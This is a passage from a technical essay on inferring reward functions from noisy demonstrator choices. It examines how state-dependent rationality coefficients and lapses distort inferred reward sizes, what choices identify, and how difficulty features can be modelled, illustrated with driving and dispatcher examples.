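|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 2.94 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 2.94 | 1.39 |

Lapses shrink the inferred size of large reward gaps far more than that of small ones. Suppose a demonstrator's rationality coefficient is 2 between lapses. A gap of 5 then gives log-odds of 10 and a gap of 500 gives log-odds of 1,000. Errors between lapses are negligible in both cases, so the inferred size of each gap reflects only the lapse rate. If the demonstrator lapses 10% of the time in the state with the gap of 5 and 40% of the time in the state with the gap of 500, a learner that ignores lapses will judge the first state 2.1 times as important as the second, when the second is actually 100 times as important as the first.

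The ratio formula still holds if β(s) is defined as the observed log-odds divided by the gap. With a 10% lapse rate, this effective coefficient is 0.59 for a gap of 5 and 0.0059 for a gap of 500. Because it is inversely proportional to the gap, the demonstrator looks least reliable where the choice matters most, even though the lapse rate is the same.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain the 10% figure, and tests a version that fits the rate of random answers to the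 data instead.

A learner that knows the lapse rate can undo the compression, at least for small gaps, by subtracting λ/2 from the observed share of correct choices and dividing by 1 − λ to recover p. Near the ceiling, the result is extremely sensitive to small errors in the observed share. With a 10% lapse rate, an observed share of 94.5% implies log-odds of 5.2, a share of 94.9% implies 6.8, and a share of 95% implies an infinite gap. Reducing the standard error of such a share to even half a percentage point takes about 1,900 choices in the same state. The learner can therefore conclude that the gap is large but can't determine its size.

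Using one lapse rate for all states can also cause errors when comparing rewards across states. Suppose a learner assumes a 10% lapse rate everywhere, but the driver lapses 40% of the time in a hurried state. The driver then chooses correctly at most 80% of the time in that state, however large the true reward gap is. The learner corrects that 80% to 83%, so the inferred log-odds can't exceed 1.61.

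It is also hard to tell when a demonstrator has reached the ceiling. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they would persist however strong the evidence became, because errors on the easiest cases tested may just mean that those cases were not easy enough. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* describes how the pooled error rate can seem to level off when earlier choices and their outcomes bias a person one way or the other, even though no choice is random and errors would keep falling with stronger evidence. A learner that treated such errors as lapses would discard information about the size of the gap.

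### Feature weights shared across states

So far the learner has estimated each state's value gap separately. More often, it estimates one weight for each reward feature, such as minutes lost or near misses, and uses that weight in every state. The value gap in a state is then the sum, over all features, of the feature's weight times the long-run difference the choice makes to that feature.

The same problem arises in sociology when researchers compare groups. In *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Allison (1999) analysed the promotions of 301 male and 177 female biochemists in American universities. He fitted separate weights for men and women to the log-odds of promotion, and each additional published article appeared to raise the odds by about 8% for men and 4% for women. Unequal treatment could explain this gap, but so could a difference in unmeasured variation. Each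 fitted weight is the underlying weight divided by the spread of everything the researcher did not measure, and Allison thought that women's careers in that period probably varied more for unmeasured reasons. A larger spread would shrink all the women's weights by the same factor.

Allison then fitted a model in which articles and the other measured influences had the same underlying weights for both sexes and only the spread differed. In this model, the men's spread was 26% below the women's, and the fit was not significantly worse than with separate weights (p = 0.13). The difference in spread could therefore account for the gap between 8% and 4%. This doesn't prove that departments treated men and women alike, and Allison warned against drawing substantive conclusions from regressions this simplified.

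The spread is the reciprocal of the rationality coefficient. Tutz and Berger (2019), in *Tree-Structured Scale Effects in Binary and Ordinal Regression*, give the same result in general form. If the spread in one group is half that in the other, the effects in that group look twice as strong. Replacing the two groups of people with easy and hard states gives the ratio formula. Allison notes that unequal spreads cannot turn a positive weight into a negative one, so effects keep their direction, as they do in reward learning.

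Reward learners usually fit one set of weights to all states. Suppose that the driver values a minute at 1 and avoiding a near miss at 3, and that the rationality coefficient is still 3 in the car park and 0.5 at the roundabout. Choices in the car park involve only a minute, while each choice at the roundabout involves either a minute or a near miss. The driver's choices therefore provide evidence of concern for time in both places, but of concern for safety only at the roundabout, where the driver is unreliable.

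For near misses the log-odds are 3 × 0.5, and a learner with β = 1 gives them a weight of 1.5. Its weight for a minute has to fit choices with log-odds of 3 in the car park and 0.5 at the roundabout. With equal numbers of each, 79% of the choices about time are correct, and the best single weight is 1.31. The result depends on where the observer happened to be watching:

| Share of time choices seen in the car park | Inferred weight of a minute | Inferred weight of a near miss | Near miss ÷ minute |
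|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.31 | 1.50 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.44 | 1.50 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.5 |

The driver's values are the same in every row. Only the first row gives the true ratio, because there the learner saw both features under the same coefficient. In the other rows, the learner underweights near misses relative to minutes, as it would any feature that appears mostly in hard states. If collisions also happen mostly in hard traffic, the learner would underweight safety.

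Because the states share weights, an error in the size of a reward can also make the learner rank actions wrongly in a new state. Suppose the automated car reaches a new junction where avoiding a near miss takes two minutes. By the driver's values, waiting is better by 3 − 2 = 1. With the weights from the middle row, waiting is worse by 1.12, so the car pulls out, even though the learner identified the better action in every state it observed.

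More observations of the same kind do not remove the bias. In *The Plateau Problem in the Heteroskedastic Probit Model*, Freeman, Keele and colleagues (2015) contrast this with ordinary linear regression, where unequal noise makes the stated margins of error wrong but leaves the estimated weights unbiased. Linear regression works with measured quantities, and noise makes these less precise without systematically shrinking them. A choice between two actions has no measured size, so the learner must infer one from the amount of noise alone.

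### When the distortion does no harm

If two states have equal coefficients and the learner estimates their gaps separately, it gets the ratio of the gaps right. When the estimates share weights, equal coefficients in the two states are not enough, because a third state with a different coefficient can distort a weight that both of them use.

Unequal coefficients affect a decision only if the reward ratio at which the best choice changes lies between the true ratio and the inferred one. Suppose an attempt to secure the roundabout would succeed one time in four, while securing the car park was still certain. The expected reward would then be 0.75 for the roundabout and 1 for the car park, so the learner would be right to choose the car park even though it had inferred the wrong reward sizes.

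The result also depends on what happens in the state that the planner leaves alone. Earlier, the planner had to accept the worse action there. If the driver takes over instead, the value of securing a state is the driver's error rate times the gap, which is 0.05 for the car park and 0.55 for the roundabout. Using its inferred gaps, the learner gets 0.14 and 0.27 and correctly chooses the roundabout. The driver's frequent mistakes made the roundabout seem unimportant, but they also make help there more useful. If the driver were right less than about 58% of the time at the roundabout, the learner would put the car park first again.

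Using one β for every state can cause errors when a machine must rank imperfect policies as well as optimal ones. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies in an environment identically only if they differ by no more than a common positive factor and two kinds of harmless adjustment. One moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. The other adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. None of these changes affects the ratio between the gaps in two states. So when β(s) differs between two states that both have a positive gap, a learner with one β will misrank at least some policies.

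Changes in the demonstrator's reliability over time do little harm to a machine that needs only the best action in each observed state. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning and whose average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An observer can guess that the best action in each state is the one the demonstrator took there last. The total loss from these guesses exceeds the demonstrator's by at most the number of states. But for any method of estimating the reward, there is a demonstrator of this kind for whom the estimated sizes stay wrong by an amount that does not shrink. The paper's method for a learning demonstrator who follows the Boltzmann rule does estimate sizes accurately, but its model uses one β in all states.

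The distortion is harmless if the only aim is to predict the demonstrator in the same states. When the learner estimates each gap separately, its assumed β times its inferred gap equals β(s) · Δ(s) exactly, so it correctly predicts 95% in the car park and 82% at the roundabout. Testing the learner on fresh choices from those states will therefore not expose the error. Giving every state its own coefficient does not solve the problem. Lerner (2024) observes in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* that, with a single demonstrator, nothing in the model identifies which parameters belong to the reward and which to the reliability.

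## What choices alone reveal when every state has its own coefficient

Lerner's observation can be stated precisely. For any set of positive coefficients, one for each state, there is a reward under which a demonstrator with those coefficients would make exactly the observed choices. An observer who knows nothing about the coefficients can therefore make a mistake in one state look as bad as they like relative to a mistake in another.

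### A reward for every set of coefficients

Let π(a|s) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. Suppose the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally, and the observer has so much data that they know π exactly. They also know how each action changes the state, and the discount rate γ is below 1. Now choose any positive β(s) and any number V(s) for each state, and define

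A(s, a) = [log π(a|s) − max log π(b|s)] / β(s),

where the maximum runs over all actions b in the state. A is zero for the most frequent action and negative for any action the demonstrator takes less often. Then define the reward

r(s, a) = A(s, a) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)],

where E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the states that may follow action a.

To check that this reward produces the observed behaviour, suppose for the moment that V(s′) is the value of acting as well as possible from s′ onwards. The long-run value of an action is then

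Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] = A(s, a) + V(s).

The largest A in each state is zero, so the largest Q is V(s). V therefore satisfies the optimality condition that a state's value equals the value of its best action. With γ below 1, only one function satisfies this condition, so V is the optimal value. Under the Boltzmann rule with coefficient β(s), the probability of action a is proportional to exp(β(s)[A(s, a) + V(s)]). The terms in V(s) and the maximum are the same for every action in the state, so they cancel and leave exp(log π(a|s)), which is π(a|s).

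The formula also covers every possible explanation. For any reward and coefficients that produce π, putting the corresponding optimal values V into the formula returns the original reward.

Setting V to zero everywhere gives the simplest example. The best action in each state then earns nothing, and any other action costs exactly its value gap. In the earlier example, the driver chose the better action 95% of the time in the car park and 82% of the time at the roundabout, which gives log-odds of 3 and 1.5. The true coefficients were 3 and 0.5, but every row of this table predicts the same choices:

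| β, car park | β, roundabout | Gap, car park | Gap, roundabout | Roundabout ÷ car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 100 | 3 | 0.03 |

This is also why the learner in the previous section could predict the driver's choices exactly with the wrong coefficients. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for any policy that takes every action with positive probability, there is a reward that reproduces it, even if β is the same in every state.

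Preferring simple explanations may make matters worse, because one coefficient is simpler than a hundred. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2018 theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann about learners that infer the reward and the model of behaviour together. Such a learner cannot rule out every degenerate solution by looking for the simplest combination of the two.

### What a known coefficient would leave open

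Some of this freedom remains even when the observer knows β, because each choice reflects both the immediate reward and the value of the states it leads to, and the policy does not separate the two. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that with a known coefficient, every function V gives exactly one reward that explains the policy. They use the "soft" values mentioned earlier, which include a bonus for randomness, so their formula does not subtract the maximum. The proof above otherwise follows theirs.

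For the ordinary Boltzmann rule with a fixed β, Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution over next states, the two harmless adjustments from the previous section.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ is 5 at the roundabout and zero elsewhere, the driver gains 5γ on arriving and loses 5 on leaving, and the two cancel once the loss is discounted by one step. For a driver already at the roundabout, every action becomes worse by 5, so the gaps between their values stay the same. In the formula above, V(s) − γE[V(s′)] is potential shaping with Φ = −V.

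Redistribution matters when the reward depends on the next state as well as on the action. Suppose that pulling out leads to a clear road nine times in ten and to a forced stop otherwise. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of 1 for the clear road and −9 for the forced stop. Only the average affects the driver's choices, so an observer cannot tell which reward is correct. But if traffic changed so that forced stops were twice as common, the first reward would still average 0 while the second would average −1. Skalse and Abate's earlier warning about changed transition probabilities rests on this ambiguity, and it applies even if only one state changes.

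*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the fixed-coefficient result beyond finite sets of states and actions. With a fixed number of steps, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for actions or situations that occur with probability zero.

With n states and k actions in each, a reward r(s, a) consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. As Cao and colleagues note, the difference is n, which matches the n values V(s) that the observer is free to choose. Each unknown coefficient adds one more free number.

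| What the observer knows | Free numbers in the reward | With 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| β is known | n | 10 |
| One unknown β applies to all states | n + 1 | 11 |
| Each state has its own unknown β(s) | 2n | 20 |

(This assumes that the demonstrator has some preference in every state. If all actions in a state are equally likely, all its gaps are zero whatever the coefficient.)

When β is known, choices leave n numbers undetermined, but these don't affect any gap. If β is unknown but the same in every state, the only other thing left undetermined is the overall unit of reward. Letting the coefficient vary by state adds n − 1 more unknowns, the ratios of coefficients between states, and these ratios distort cross-state comparisons.

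With ten states and two actions in each, the reward has 20 numbers. The choices still show which action is better in each state, but they put no numerical constraint on the reward. With three actions in each state, the reward has 30 numbers, and the choices still put ten numerical constraints on them, one for each state.

### What survives within one state

Changing β(s) multiplies every inferred gap in a state by the same positive number. This cannot change which action is better, and it cancels from the ratio of two gaps:

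[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / [Q(s, a) − Q(s, c)] = [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] / [log π(a|s) − log π(c|s)].

Suppose that at a junction the driver waits 64% of the time, edges forward 32% of the time and pulls out 4% of the time. The log-odds are 0.69 for waiting over edging forward and 2.77 for waiting over pulling out. Compared with waiting, pulling out therefore loses four times as much value as edging forward. The losses are 0.69 and 2.77 if β is 1, and 6.9 and 27.7 if β is 0.1, but their ratio is the same. This ratio is the one constraint per state that remained in the count for three actions.

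The ratio depends on the Boltzmann rule. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a wider family of choice rules, in which another strongly convex, smooth function of the choice probabilities replaces the entropy term. Its conditions for identifying the reward stay the same across the family, but the recovered reward changes with the function, so a different rule could change the factor of 4.

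The ratio is also correct only if the same coefficient applies to every comparison in a state. In Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan experiment, difficulty depended on which two plans people were comparing. The factor of 4 is wrong if the driver can easily compare waiting with edging forward but has to judge the speed of traffic to compare waiting with pulling out.

Lapses remove even this information about size. A driver with an epsilon-greedy policy takes the best action except when choosing at random. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, such a policy reveals which action has the highest expected value but not how far behind the others are. The driver takes the worse actions equally often, so an observer can't rank them.

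Mixing lapses with Boltzmann choice preserves the order of the actions, since lapses add the same amount to each action's share. But the observer cannot recover the ratio of losses without knowing the lapse rate. If the driver at the junction lapses 9% of the time, lapses contribute three percentage points to each action. Subtracting them leaves 61, 29 and 1, and the inferred loss from pulling out is then 5.5 times the loss from edging forward. At a lapse rate of 12%, lapses account for every instance of pulling out, and the inferred ratio is infinite. The same observed choices are compatible with any ratio from 4 upwards.

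### Linking states through a shared pair of outcomes

An observer can compare reward gaps across states if one gap is known to be the same in both. Suppose option x is better than option y by 1 in both a calm state and a rushed state. The demonstrator's coefficient is 2 when calm and 0.5 when rushed, so the log-odds of choosing x over y are 2 and 0.5. An observer who knows that the gap is the same can infer from these log-odds that the coefficient is four times as large in the calm state.

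Suppose the rushed state also offers an option w, and the log-odds of choosing x over w there are 2. A learner with a single β would conclude that this reward gap equals the gap between x and y, because the log-odds of choosing x over y in the calm state are also 2. But dividing by the rushed coefficient of 0.5 gives a gap of 4 between x and w.

The observer can work this out without knowing either coefficient. In the rushed state, the gap between x and w is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 times the gap between x and y, because β(s) cancels in a ratio within one state. The gap between x and y then serves as a shared unit for both states. If the calm state has another option z, and the log-odds of x over z are 6, the gap between x and z is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 units. Choosing w in the rushed state is therefore a worse mistake than choosing z in the calm state, even though the raw log-odds are 2 for w and 6 for z.

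Such links can form a chain. If the rushed state shares a different pair of options with a third state, the observer can compare all three states, even if the calm state and the third state have no options in common.

The driver's choices in the previous section already contained a shared pair. The driver sometimes chose whether to save a minute in both the car park and the roundabout, and a minute was worth the same in each place. The log-odds for saving a minute were 3 in the car park and 0.5 at the roundabout, and the log-odds for avoiding a near miss at the roundabout were 1.5. Avoiding a near miss is therefore worth 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3 minutes, which is correct.

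Links can be imprecise. With 400 choices among x, y and w in the rushed state, the estimated gap of 4 has a standard error of about 0.9. Most of this error comes from estimating the log-odds between x and y. The gap is calculated by dividing by these log-odds, and because they are only 0.5, a small error in them changes the result a lot. A shared pair is most useful when the demonstrator clearly prefers one option but still chooses the other often enough to measure.

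Transport researchers use the same cancellation to measure willingness to pay. They divide the weight people put on travel time by the weight they put on cost, which gives the monetary value of an hour. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains that a factor multiplying all the weights cancels from every such ratio. A traveller who chooses more erratically when tired can therefore still reveal the same value of time, provided tiredness changes only the coefficient.

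A change in the weight on cost alone does not cancel. In one of Hess's examples, income affects how much people mind paying, which changes their willingness to pay for everything else by the same proportion. An analyst who treated income as a change in the coefficient would miss this effect.

The same problem limits the use of shared pairs. Suppose that when the driver is in a hurry, tolls affect the log-odds half as much as they do at leisure, while the effect of minutes is unchanged. One explanation is that money matters as much as ever, the coefficient has halved, and a minute has become twice as valuable. Another is that the coefficient and the value of a minute are unchanged, and money matters half as much. Both explanations give the same value of a minute in money, but they disagree about how much a minute in a hurry is worth compared with a minute at leisure. The choices fit both equally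 well, so the observer has to decide on other grounds whether money or a minute has a constant value.

When decisions come in sequence, the shared gap must be a gap in long-run value. Two states may both offer a left turn and a right turn, but those turns can lead to different places. The gap is sure to be shared if each action has the same consequences in both states and the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards is also the same in both.

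### Rewards that depend on the state alone

The proof at the start of this section allowed the reward to depend on the action in any way. Designers often assume instead that the reward depends only on the state, written r(s), so an action matters only because of the states it leads to. This restriction can create shared pairs automatically.

With such a reward, the long-run value of an action is

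Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where P(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ and the sum runs over all next states. Pick one reference action a₀ in each state. Write u(s) for 1/β(s), and ℓ(s, a) for the observed log-odds of a over a₀. Subtracting Q(s, a₀) from Q(s, a) removes r(s), and the difference must equal u(s)ℓ(s, a). This gives

γ Σ [P(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, a₀)] V(s′) − u(s) ℓ(s, a) = 0.

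If the observer knows the dynamics and the discount rate, the only unknowns are V and u, and the equations are linear in both. Any solution with positive u gives a reward that explains the choices. This reward, r(s), equals V(s) minus γ times the highest average V(s′) that any action achieves.

There are n(k − 1) equations and 2n unknowns. Two degrees of freedom always remain: a constant added to every V, and a positive factor multiplying every V and every u. Neither affects the ratio of two gaps. To determine everything else, the observer needs 2n − 2 independent equations. Two actions per state give n equations, which is too few if there are more than two states. Three actions give 2n equations, which appears to be enough.

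Counting equations does not prove that the choices identify the reward, because some equations may be redundant. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for the case where the observer knows the coefficient and each action leads to one definite state. They call two states linked if the demonstrator can reach both from the same state by different actions, or if a chain of such links connects them. In this case, the choices identify the reward, up to an added constant, exactly when all states are linked.

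Their condition is no longer sufficient when the coefficients are unknown. One example has five states with three actions each. Each action leads to one of the states listed below, and γ is 0.9.

| State | Can move to | Reward if β is 1 everywhere | Reward if β is 0.1 in B and C, and 1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | C, D, E | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | C, D, E | 0.0 | 0.0 |
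| D | A, B, C | −2.8 | −11.8 |
| E | A, B, C | −3.8 | −21.8 |

The two rewards, each with its own coefficients, produce the same choices. Under the first reward, β is 1 in every state, and the values V of states A to E are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The second reward changes the values of D and E to −10 and −20. This makes the gaps between options in B and C ten times as large, but the coefficients there are one tenth as large, so the log-odds stay the same. Moving from B to E instead of C is worse by 1.8 under the first reward and by 18 under the second, while moving from A to C instead of staying in A is worse by 1.8 under both.

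All five states are linked, so a known β would have identified the reward. The count requires eight equations and there are ten, but only seven are independent. States A, D and E offer one set of three destinations, and B and C offer another. The observer can compare gaps within each set, but not across the two sets, because they share only destination C and so have no gap in common. If one action in E led to D instead of B, E would offer A, C and D. The driver's choices there would show how the gap between A and C compares with the gap between C and D, and the observer could then compare all five states.

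Extra equations can be used to check the assumptions. If there are three states and the demonstrator can move from each of them to any of the three, there are six equations when only four are needed. The ratio of the log-odds for one pair of destinations to the log-odds for another must then be the same in every state. If it isn't, the reward depends on more than the state, or the observer is wrong about the dynamics or the choice rule.

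Even a system with enough independent equations can give poor estimates. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward. With unknown coefficients, this happens when the only destinations that connect two groups of states have almost equal values.

#### More environments, deadlines and gambles

Observing the same demonstrator in another environment can also help. Cao and colleagues prove that with a known coefficient, two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or in some cases two discount rates, identify even a reward that depends on the action, up to a constant. If each state has an unknown coefficient that stays the same in both environments, the two policies must still imply the same r(s, a) for every state and action. That gives nk equations in 3n unknowns, two of which again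 remain free. Three actions per state therefore give enough equations here too, though, as before, having enough equations does not guarantee identification. The assumption that the coefficients stay the same is harder to defend, since an unfamiliar road may make the driver less reliable.

Cao and colleagues also show that choices made under a deadline can identify a reward that does not change over time, if the coefficient is known. Choices change as the deadline approaches because there is less future left to plan for. The chess evidence suggests that the coefficient can also fall as time runs out. If β may take a different value at each time step, changes in β can account for some of the changes in behaviour that this method relies on.

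Choices between gambles can reveal the relative sizes of differences in reward without relying on error rates. Skalse and colleagues note that noiseless preferences between lotteries over whole courses of behaviour determine the reward up to a positive factor and adjustments that do not affect those preferences. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the driver can either go to state M for certain or take a road that usually leads to a better state K but sometimes to a worse state J. The driver prefers the risky road when the chance of J is 20%, but prefers M when it is 30%. The loss from ending up in M instead of K must then be between 20% and 30% of the loss from ending up in J instead of K.

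This conclusion depends only on the sign of each gap, so it holds for any positive β(s), and lapses don't affect it. But it assumes that the driver weights each probability correctly, which people in lottery experiments often appear not to do.

### How noise assumptions shape inferred preferences

Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from risky choices. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) observe in *Time Will Tell* that an analyst can learn nothing about preferences from choices without assumptions about how noise is distributed, and can "learn" anything with suitable assumptions. They call this well known but rarely stated.

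In Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' version of the limit, choices alone may not reveal even the sign of the difference in value between two options. Suppose a person's impression of how much better x is than y is +1 on 60% of occasions and −2 on the other 40%. The average is −0.2, so y is better on average, but the person chooses x most of the time. Assuming that demonstrators favour the better action rules out this case, as does assuming that noise is symmetric around the true gap, which economists often do. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to avoid such an assumption in many cases.

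They also describe a finding by Buschena and Zilberman from 2000 on whether people follow expected utility, which values a gamble by weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability, or one of the alternatives that economists call non-expected utility. The data favoured the alternatives when the analysis assumed the same amount of noise in every problem, but none of them improved on expected utility when an analysis of the same choices let the noise vary between problems.

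Suppose people choose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45. In a second problem, they choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Both winning chances are a quarter of what they were, so under expected utility the gap between the options is also a quarter as large. Suppose 77% prefer the $30 option in the first problem, which gives log-odds of 1.2. If the coefficient on the utility gap is the same in both problems, the log-odds in the second should be 0.3, so about 57% should choose the $30 option. If 69% choose it instead, the log-odds are 0.8. An analyst who assumes a constant coefficient would reject expected utility, but a coefficient 2.7 times as large in the second problem would explain the result equally well.

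If most people chose the $30 option in the first problem and the $45 option in the second, a varying coefficient could not explain the switch, because no positive coefficient can change the sign of the gap. An observer who assumes that people favour the better option could then reject expected utility without knowing how the noise varies.

Enke and Shubatt's lottery data give a less one-sided result than Buschena and Zilberman's. Prospect theory explained more of the choices than average payouts did, even when the coefficient could vary with complexity. Enke and Shubatt could separate the effect of complexity from that of preferences because they had measured complexity in a task with known answers, which gave them information about β(s) that the lottery choices could not.

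## Predicting the coefficient from features of the state

Most observers have no task with known answers on which to measure a demonstrator's reliability. They usually know other features of each state, such as how much time the driver had, how many cars were in view or whether it was dark. If reliability depends on these features through a rule, the observer needs to estimate only that rule rather than a separate coefficient for every state.

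A common choice of rule is

β(s) = exp(z(s) · w),

where z(s) is a list of numbers describing how difficult state s is, and w holds one weight per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The exponential keeps β positive, so that each extra unit of a feature multiplies β by a fixed factor. A feature with a weight of −0.7, for example, roughly halves the coefficient with each unit. The list contains no constant, because a constant would multiply every β by the same number, and choices cannot distinguish that from a change in the unit of reward.

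With ten states and two features, two weights replace the nine unknown ratios between coefficients. Statisticians have used this formula since 1980 under the name location-scale model. Tutz and Berger write the spread of the noise as exp(z · γ), so their γ is −w.

### Fitting reward and reliability together

Maximum likelihood picks the reward and the difficulty weights that make the observed choices most probable. The fit can go as follows:

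1. Guess the reward weights θ and set w to zero, so that β is 1 everywhere.
2. Compute the long-run values that θ implies, and from them the value gap Δ(s) in every observed state.
3. Compute the probability of each observed choice. With two actions, the better one has probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s)Δ(s))).
4. Hold w fixed and move θ a little in the direction that raises the sum of the log probabilities.
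5. Hold θ fixed and do the same for w. Go back to step 2 and repeat until neither changes.

In step 5, each choice changes w by (y − p) · β(s)Δ(s) · z(s), where y is 1 if the demonstrator took the better action and 0 otherwise. If the driver errs more in the dark than the current fit predicts, the weight on darkness falls. Step 4 uses the same difference y − p to update θ, so a surprising error can lower either the coefficient or the gap.

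Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, alternate in this way on people's choices between language-model answers. They use a weighted sum for the coefficient instead of an exponential, so their objective has no false optimum in θ when w is fixed, or in w when θ is fixed, but it may have one when both vary. They prove that the alternation gets close to the true values if it starts near enough to them. With the exponential, the objective can have false optima in w even when the reward is fixed, so it is prudent to start the fit from several points.

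The proof also requires the two sets of features to be only weakly related. That is plausible in the paper's setting, where the coefficient depends on who is judging and the reward depends on what they judge. For a driver, both sets describe the same state, and heavy traffic brings both difficulty and near misses.

Liu and colleagues fitted a model to 42,306 comparisons from 1,500 annotators. The estimated coefficient was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had ever used a language model directly. The margins of error are tiny, about 0.006 for the older group, but they were calculated as if all comparisons were independent, even though each annotator supplied 28 on average.

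### What a feature must leave alone

The formula can separate reliability from reward only if some feature changes how reliably the demonstrator chooses without changing the reward. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction.

Suppose an ambulance dispatcher's phone system sometimes allows a minute for a decision and sometimes only five seconds. The dispatcher picks the better of two ambulances 95% of the time with a minute and 73% with five seconds. If the gap between the ambulances is the same in both cases, the coefficient β must be about 3 times as large with a minute (2.94 ÷ 0.99). If β is 1 with a minute, it is 0.34 with five seconds, which corresponds to a weight of −1.09 on a feature that is 1 under time pressure and 0 otherwise.

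The dispatcher is always under pressure when choosing between hospitals, and chooses correctly 88% of the time. When planning the next day's rota, the dispatcher always has a minute to think and is right 99% of the time.

| Decision | Time | Correct | Log-odds | β | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | one minute | 95% | 2.94 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Ambulance | five seconds | 73% | 0.99 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
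| Hospital | five seconds | 88% | 1.99 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Rota | one minute | 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 4.6 |

The hospital choice matters twice as much as the ambulance choice, although its log-odds are lower than those of the unhurried ambulance choice. An observer could get this factor of two from the five-second rows alone, since both have the same coefficient. If the dispatcher made 200 choices of each kind, the factor would have a standard error of about 0.4. To compare the hospital with the rota, the observer also needs the unhurried ambulance choices, because the dispatcher never plans the rota in a hurry. With the correction, the hospital gap is 1.3 times the rota gap. With a single β, it would look less than half as large.

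The calculation fails if calls are short because they are serious. Suppose the patients in hurried calls are sicker, and every gap doubles. The fall in log-odds from 2.94 to 0.99 would then combine a doubled gap with a coefficient that had dropped by a factor of 6. The fit would still give a factor of 3, and it would put the hospital gap in a hurried call at 5.9 when it was 11.8. More data would not reveal the error, because both accounts predict the same choices. Tutz and Berger point out that a scale effect can also represent an interaction, meaning that the feature changes how strongly other variables affect the choice.

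If the phone system sets the time limit at random, hurried calls are on average no more serious than others. But the limit itself can still change the stakes, for example if the dispatcher is fined for answering late.

### Whether pressure scales every decision alike

The example also assumed that the five-second limit cuts the coefficient by the same factor for every decision. An observer can test this with decisions that the dispatcher makes under both time limits. If the assumption holds, the ratio of the two log-odds should be the same for each decision.

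Suppose the dispatcher picks the better road 90% of the time with a minute to decide. Scaling by the ambulance factor predicts 68% with five seconds. If the observed figure is 82%, pressure has divided the log-odds by only 1.4. With 200 choices in each condition, the difference from the prediction is 2.8 standard errors, enough to reject a common factor. If the observed figure were 75%, the divisor would be 2, and the test would usually fail to detect the difference. Decisions with accuracy near 100% are little use for this test. The table implies that the dispatcher would choose the right hospital 99.7% of the time with a minute, but a lapse rate of 1% would cap accuracy at 99.5%.

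With several decisions, the observer fits one pressure weight for all of them, then a separate weight for each, and checks whether the separate weights improve the fit by more than chance would explain. A single weight fitting well enough does not confirm the exclusion condition, since this would also happen if pressure doubled every gap. If the separate weights do fit better, the observer cannot tell whether pressure lowered the coefficient unevenly or changed the value of some decisions.

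Time limits probably affect some choices more than others. A five-second limit hardly harms a choice that takes two seconds, but it may turn one that needs arithmetic into a guess. Anderson and colleagues found that accuracy in chess falls sharply in the last ten seconds, but they did not compare the size of the drop across individual positions.

In consumer research, Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, let the coefficient depend on the number of options per question and the number of questions in the survey. Respondents chose most consistently with five options and six questions. Estimates of willingness to pay also changed with both numbers. Changing only the coefficient would not have affected these estimates, because it cancels out of willingness to pay, so the extra options and questions seem to have altered the relative weights too.

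Interaction features are a partial remedy. For example, a feature that multiplies time pressure by the number of options lets the model predict that time pressure increases errors more when there are more options. Each added feature must also satisfy the exclusion condition.

Features can also miss part of the difficulty. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, an unfinished survey study, asked people to rate how hard each choice was, and the usual measures of complexity did not fully explain the ratings. If the true coefficient is exp(z(s) · w + u(s)), where u(s) is the part the features miss, the inferred gap in that state is the true gap multiplied by exp(u(s)), so a u(s) of −0.5 makes the inferred gap 39% too small.

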